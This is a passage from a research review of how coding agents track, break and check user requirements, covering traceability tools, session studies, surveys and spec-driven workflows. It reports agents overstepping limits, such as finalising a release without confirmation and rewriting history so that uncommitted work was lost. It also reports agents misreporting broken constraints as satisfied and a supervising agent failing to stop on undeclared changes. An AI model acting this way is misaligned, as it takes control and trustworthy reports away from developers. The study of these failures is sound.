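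The links don't need to be recovered later if the agent records them as it works. The five-agent system in *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this while turning a written description into a program. The agents clarify the requirements, design the program, write the code, test it and maintain the links.

TraceDev's linking agent first has a model match each requirement to part of the design. A program then checks whether the code defines or calls the corresponding element. If a link is missing, the agent reports it to the designer or developer agent, for up to three rounds. In one example, another system's generated code omitted the condition that a user must be logged in. TraceDev aims to catch such omissions by detecting that the condition has no link to the design.

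On a set of tourism tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, TraceDev's programs passed 53.6% of the tests, compared with 23.4% and 18.7% for two existing multi-agent systems. Those systems differ from TraceDev in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the links helped.

In tests with DeepSeek V3.2, Chen and colleagues removed one agent at a time. Without the linking agent, the share of expected functions that a model judge found in the code fell from 54.8% to 39.9%. Without the testing agent, the share of tests passed fell from 47.2% to 13.9%, the worst result of any version. Links seem to help prevent omissions, but testing did more to make the programs work. Some of the linking agent's benefit may come from the extra rounds of revision, since removing the agent removed those too.

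With Schlathölter's ReqToCode system, a broken link stops the build. In the logging service, after R5 was withdrawn at turn 30, its generated item would first produce warnings and later disappear. Any code or test that still referred to it would then fail to build.

ReqToCode is weaker when a requirement changes but keeps its identifier. If R4 switched from CSV to JSON, every reference to R4 would remain valid and the old code would still build. ReqToCode can only flag that the requirement has changed since somebody last edited the code. Giving the JSON requirement a new identifier and removing R4 would avoid this, because every reference to R4 would then break.

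ReqToCode also depends on programmers adding the references. If the assistant never labelled the debug endpoint as R5, the endpoint would remain after R5 was withdrawn, and the build would still succeed. Languages that don't check names before a program runs need extra tools. Schlathölter uses ReqToCode in its own development but hasn't measured whether it reduces errors.

### What a link proves

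A link records a claim that some code or test satisfies a requirement, and the claim may be false. ReqToCode's references and TraceDev's links both have this weakness. TraceDev's links can show that a method exists, but not that it does the right thing.

A program can fail every requirement even when every requirement has a link. The matrix therefore also needs to record the result of each check, and someone must compare the check with the user's own words.

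Nearly all of this research starts from existing documents. SpecGuardBench takes requirements from descriptions of software features, and the link-recovery studies use project documents. TraceDev needs use cases, which are structured descriptions of how a person interacts with a system, and would need new rules to read other formats. ReqToCode reads requirements from a management tool or a structured file.

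A register has a similar form, so these methods might work with one if its entries are correct. No study here traces requirements from the dialogue into a register and then to the checks, or measures whether agents update their checks correctly after a user changes or withdraws a requirement.

Multiplying two earlier results shows roughly how errors could accumulate. If a model records 89% of lasting requirements and writes fully successful checks for 63% of those, only about 56% of the user's requirements will have a reliable check. The two figures come from different systems and tasks, and a current frontier model may do better at recording requirements. A user who reviews both the register and the checks could raise the 56%, but nobody has measured by how much.

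## What professional users report

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests that researchers designed. Reports from people who use coding agents at work are less controlled, but they show which problems arise in ordinary use. The table ranks five kinds of report by how well they can show the rate at which an agent breaks stated requirements. A repository is a software project's stored files and their change history.

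| Evidence | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Session records | What the user and the agent wrote | They come from volunteers or one company, and a model labels the failures |
| Surveys | How many people recognise a problem | Answers depend on memory and don't count failures |
| Interviews | How people work, and why | Few participants, most of them enthusiasts |
| Repositories | Which files a project keeps and when they changed | They don't show whether anyone read or followed the files |
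| Single accounts | One person's experience in detail | Nobody knows how typical it is |

### Broken rules in real sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct count, drawn from 20,574 sessions in 1,639 repositories. A model searched the sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or complained about its work. A second pass discarded nearly half of these as unsupported by the transcript, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

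The most common complaint, found in 38.3% of the episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. Others marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had asked for. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, but the agent turned it into a full migration.

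The 38.3% figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents break requirements. It probably also overstates the share of all failures that involve broken constraints, because developers tend to object when an agent ignores an instruction but may fix a small bug themselves without mentioning it.

The same caution applies to comparisons between tools. Broken constraints made up 49.5% of episodes when developers ran the agent from the command line and 32.3% when they used it inside a code editor. But command-line sessions had fewer episodes of any kind, 0.051 per user message compared with 0.132. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough rate of broken constraints:

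command line: 0.495 × 0.051 ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 per hundred messages

editor: 0.323 × 0.132 ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 per hundred messages

Broken constraints also grew as a share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. Complaints per message fell over the same period, so the larger share doesn't mean that agents broke more constraints.

Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of the episodes to lost context and 36.5% to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. They could not determine the cause of another 26.9%. This fits the recall-probe experiments, in which models often broke requirements they could restate. However, the typical session was too short to lose much context, with a median of five user messages on the command line and three in an editor. A transcript also does not necessarily show whether the harness still included an instruction in the model's input,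 so a rule lost in compaction can look like one the agent ignored. Cause was the hardest thing to label, and the two human annotators agreed on it only 65% of the time.

Agents also misreported their own work in 22.6% of episodes. In more than a quarter of these episodes, the agent broke a constraint, usually one it had reported as satisfied.

The best source for a rate per task is *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which studied 42,920 records of agent runs at Meta. A model judged that the agent had not followed instructions in 15.95% of them and had made unrequested changes in 6.62%. The researchers required at least 80% of such verdicts to be right, so up to a fifth of the flagged runs may have been fine. The category for not following instructions is also broad and includes explaining too much. Its rate was 18.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2% with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5,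 though newer models have since overtaken both.

Wink is a program that monitors the agent and inserts a reminder when the agent strays from its task. After one reminder about a departure from the request, agents recovered in 88% of cases, according to a model judge. Some of them might have recovered without the reminder. Better evidence comes from a 15-day trial in which half the company's traffic ran without Wink. Engineers had to intervene significantly less often in the half that used it.

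Users push back far more often than these rates suggest. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share them. Claude Code users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in 50.2% of turns. Many of those objections were bug reports or requests for adjustments, and a model rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for overall success. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users mostly had to notice misunderstandings themselves.

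Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by how the user behaved. In the most common type, the user kept the same goal but repeatedly corrected details. Sessions in which the user changed the goal partway through made up 4.6% of those where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of the others. Complete changes of direction therefore seem fairly rare, although a change like the logging service's switch from CSV to JSON probably wouldn't count as one.

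The two studies of public sessions don't confirm each other independently, since Tang and colleagues included 5,785 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat.

### Explaining the project again

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They recruited through social media and a paid panel, so the percentages describe these respondents and not developers in general. Of the respondents, 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, and 25% often lost progress after an unexpected context reset. One described spending "more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

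A reset can wipe out a half-finished investigation and leave every requirement intact, so losing progress doesn't always mean losing requirements. In a smaller survey in *Hedwig* (2026), 9 of 21 experienced users named outdated or incorrect context as a main concern. That concern is closer to the problem of requirements that no longer apply.

In Microsoft's *I Wasted 68 Minutes a Day Re-Explaining My Code* (2026), a sales engineer reports spending 68 minutes a day bringing the agent up to date after compactions and in new sessions. This figure has the weakest support of those reported here, because it comes from one person's timing over one week, in a post that promotes the engineer's own tool. A requirements register would have saved only part of that time, since much of it was spent pointing the agent to the right files and a failing test.

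### Changes outside the request

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of respondents said they stepped in because the agent had changed more than they asked. Only misunderstanding the task (65%) and choosing a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) were more common reasons. Tang and colleagues found overreach in 10.2% of their episodes. The agent sometimes took a question as permission to edit the code or added unrequested infrastructure to a narrow task.

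Stating the boundary may prevent much of this. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, cite a pilot experiment by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of harmless tasks. When the prompt ended by stating what the agent was and wasn't authorised to do, the agent never went beyond the request. When the researchers removed only that passage, the agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs. The pilot used a single model, GLM-4.6, and tested the statement only at the end of the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last through a long conversation. For the logging service, the developer could end a request with "Change only the log writer and its tests."

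Only 20% of survey respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, although some actions, such as reading a secret file, leave no trace in the finished program. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

Serious damage was rare in the recorded sessions. Tang and colleagues found 11 episodes in which the harm was hard to reverse. In most of them, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work. The transcripts don't show whether those limits had dropped out of the model's input or were still there and the agent went ahead anyway.

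In 90.5% of all episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. This was partly because developers were watching and could object, which nobody can do when an agent works unattended. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting in 3.0% and after the developer objected in 91.5%.

### Specification files as everyday traceability

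In *spec-driven development*, the developer and the agent write a specification file before the agent writes any code, and the agent works from that file. For many people who use coding agents, this is the closest they come to requirements traceability. The file remains available after the conversation ends, and some tools link its requirements to tasks or code.

The fullest account of the practice is by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, combined three sources:

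- interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released a tool for this way of working;
- 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of them relevant;
- 266 active repositories, chosen from a corpus of 73,030 and a separate collection of projects that use Kiro.

By interviewing tool makers, the researchers could compare the tools' recommended practices with what other people do. The repositories provide a check on both groups' accounts, although two tools, OpenSpec and Spec Kit, produced 89% of the files in that sample. The people who agreed to an interview were probably more enthusiastic about specifications than most developers.

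### More reliable work, more planning

Most practitioners said specifications made agents more reliable. They described less debugging, and longer tasks that needed less supervision. But the models had improved over the same period, and they couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the specifications. One team that had used specifications for months wrote on Reddit, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." The team reported that working from a specification typically took two to three times as many tokens and about twice as long as prompting the agent directly.

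Much of the extra cost comes from planning. One interviewee complained that making a plan used 80% of the tokens. Others thought the expense was worthwhile because they had less to redo later. Several tool users also found the long specifications that agents write tiring to read.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come less from the file than from having to decide what you want before handing over the task. Some interviewees noticed gaps in their own thinking when they read the agent's draft. The researchers propose testing this with three versions of the same task: the developer writes a specification and gives it to the agent, writes one but withholds it, or writes none. If the first two turn out equally well, careful planning would matter more than keeping the file. A long project would still need a record, because what the developer had in mind isn't available to the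 agent in a later session.

Using the same specification also helped people in different roles understand each other's work. A product owner told one participant, "Now I see what my developers are doing." Only a few organisations reported this benefit. People who introduced the practice to their team on their own initiative often met resistance, partly because colleagues had to change their habits before they could see any benefit.

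### Who uses the specifications, and who reads them

Most practitioners wrote specifications for large features but skipped them for small changes, bugs and one-off scripts. In the repositories, an estimated 82% of specifications described new features. One interviewee said that an urgent fix to a live system left no time for the process. Skipping this step saves effort, but a quick fix can leave the specification describing the program's old behaviour.

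Almost no participant used a published tool unmodified. Participants added company standards, dropped steps or built their own version, so a tool's official description is a poor guide to what its users do.

Tool makers mostly advise people to specify what the software should do and leave the method for a separate design document. Users often ignore this advice, and 77.6% of the specifications in the repositories included implementation detail. Three-quarters of those named specifics such as functions, files or library versions. These go out of date sooner than the requirement they serve, because developers can reorganise code without changing its behaviour.

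Most tool users read only parts of a specification or asked another agent to review it. Those who read everything usually worked in organisations where several people reviewed specifications together. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. The records contain little sign of a second human reader, though people may have discussed the files elsewhere. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, it can repeat the same misunderstanding in all three.

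### How specifications and code come apart

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways a specification and its code can come to disagree, using the example of a login session that should expire after 30 minutes. In *implementation drift*, the agent departs from the specification and sets the limit to 60 minutes. In *spec decay*, somebody later decides on 60 minutes and changes the code but leaves the old number in the specification. The files look the same in both cases, so an automatic comparison can find the mismatch but can't show which number is right. A register with the source and status of each requirement would help if somebody had recorded the later decision.

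Practitioners also disagree about what to do with a specification once the work is finished. Some keep one current version and update it, some keep a separate file for every change, and a few throw the specification away. OpenSpec keeps both a current description and past changes. The sample contained 19,067 of its archived change files and 6,644 of its current descriptions. Readers can use the archive to see how a requirement developed, but an agent that searches the whole project may find an old requirement and treat it as current.

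Another result, that 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit, may have causes other than neglect. The histories did not follow files that had moved, and OpenSpec moves each change file when the work is complete. A file written for one finished change also may not need updating.

The timing of checks is clearer evidence of a gap. Participants mainly described comparing the code with the specification when a change was completed. OpenSpec, for example, has a command that checks new code against the specification for that change. A later change to another feature can break the same requirement, and the researchers did not establish whether any of the tools would detect that. Participants who wanted continuing checks built their own, such as scheduled reviews by an agent. These were costly and not always reliable, and one participant's checking command worked only about half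 the time.

Traceability links go out of date in much the same way, and agents may make the problem worse by producing more specifications and code than anyone can check against each other.

### Better specifications and fewer bug fixes

Only one of these studies, by Claudino and colleagues, relates the quality of specifications to what happened to the software. They rated each project from 0 to 3 on ten qualities based largely on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, such as whether requirements were unambiguous and verifiable, and added up the ratings. Bug fixes made up a much smaller share of commits in the third of projects with the highest totals than in the third with the lowest.

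The difference is a correlation, and a weak one across all the projects (−0.21, where 0 means no relationship). The researchers counted a commit as a bug fix if its message began with a word such as "fix", so the count also depends on how developers word their messages. A program that scanned the code for likely bugs found almost the same number in both groups, 0.235 per thousand lines in the top third and 0.248 in the bottom third. Such a scan would miss many broken requirements, so the result isn't conclusive, but it gives little reason to think that better specifications greatly reduced the number of bugs. The best-specified projects also had larger teams, which may have more reason to write good specifications.

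Thirteen of the study's 15 interviewees agreed that requirements should have stable, unique identifiers. One participant's team kept retired requirements visible so that a changed one "does not silently disappear", which serves the same purpose as a withdrawal record. Links from requirements to the implementation had less support, and four participants opposed them. One objected that "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created". Another participant used an agent to read the links and list any requirements the code did not yet meet, so nobody had to check the links by hand.

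### Approval at every stage

Abdo and Brom examined a much stricter process they had designed for Claude Code. The user approves a document at each stage before the next one begins, and a separate agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects. During the work, a main agent gives each task to another agent, along with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares all the files with an earlier inventory and must stop if it finds a change that no task had declared.

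The researchers analysed records from nine pieces of work they had run themselves in seven projects. The agents doing the tasks mostly kept to their permitted files. The main agent was less dependable. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work in only four of those cases. It also accepted some other undeclared changes as normal, so the true count is higher than 11.

Most of the recorded changes came from the authors' requests during the work or from the computing environment. The process had no rule for amending the task list after work began, so a request in the middle of a block could look like a violation. Even a careful approval process therefore needs a way to record late requirements. It also needs a program to enforce the stop, because here the same model ran the check, judged the result and decided whether to continue.

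Abdo and Brom had no comparison group, so their records can't show whether the process produced better work. The records do show that agents could resume interrupted work from the logs and ticked task lists. A developer who has to start a new session could use the same kind of record.

### Work outside software

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming. The main exception is in the gated workflow, where five of the nine pieces of work produced books, a research dossier or a research paper. The approvals and file checks carried over to these. A file inventory can show that the agent changed the right chapter, but not whether the chapter meets its brief.

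*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes industrial robotics developers trying Claude Code during two focus days. On average, they rated its usefulness as neutral (3.0). They found it helpful for typing, documentation and spotting logic errors, but they also used it for changes as small as adding a comma, and the repeated regeneration cancelled out the time saved. They gave it no reference code from the project and almost never used the instructions prepared for the agent. Part of their difficulty was therefore in learning to use the tool, rather than in tracking requirements over a long conversation.

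The failure rates from coding sessions can't simply be applied to systems engineering, data analysis or scientific work, because a broken requirement in those fields may not cause an error message or a failed test. If an analyst tells an assistant to exclude incomplete records and the assistant later includes them, the analysis will still run and produce a plausible result. Users may complain less often, even if the assistant breaks just as many requirements.
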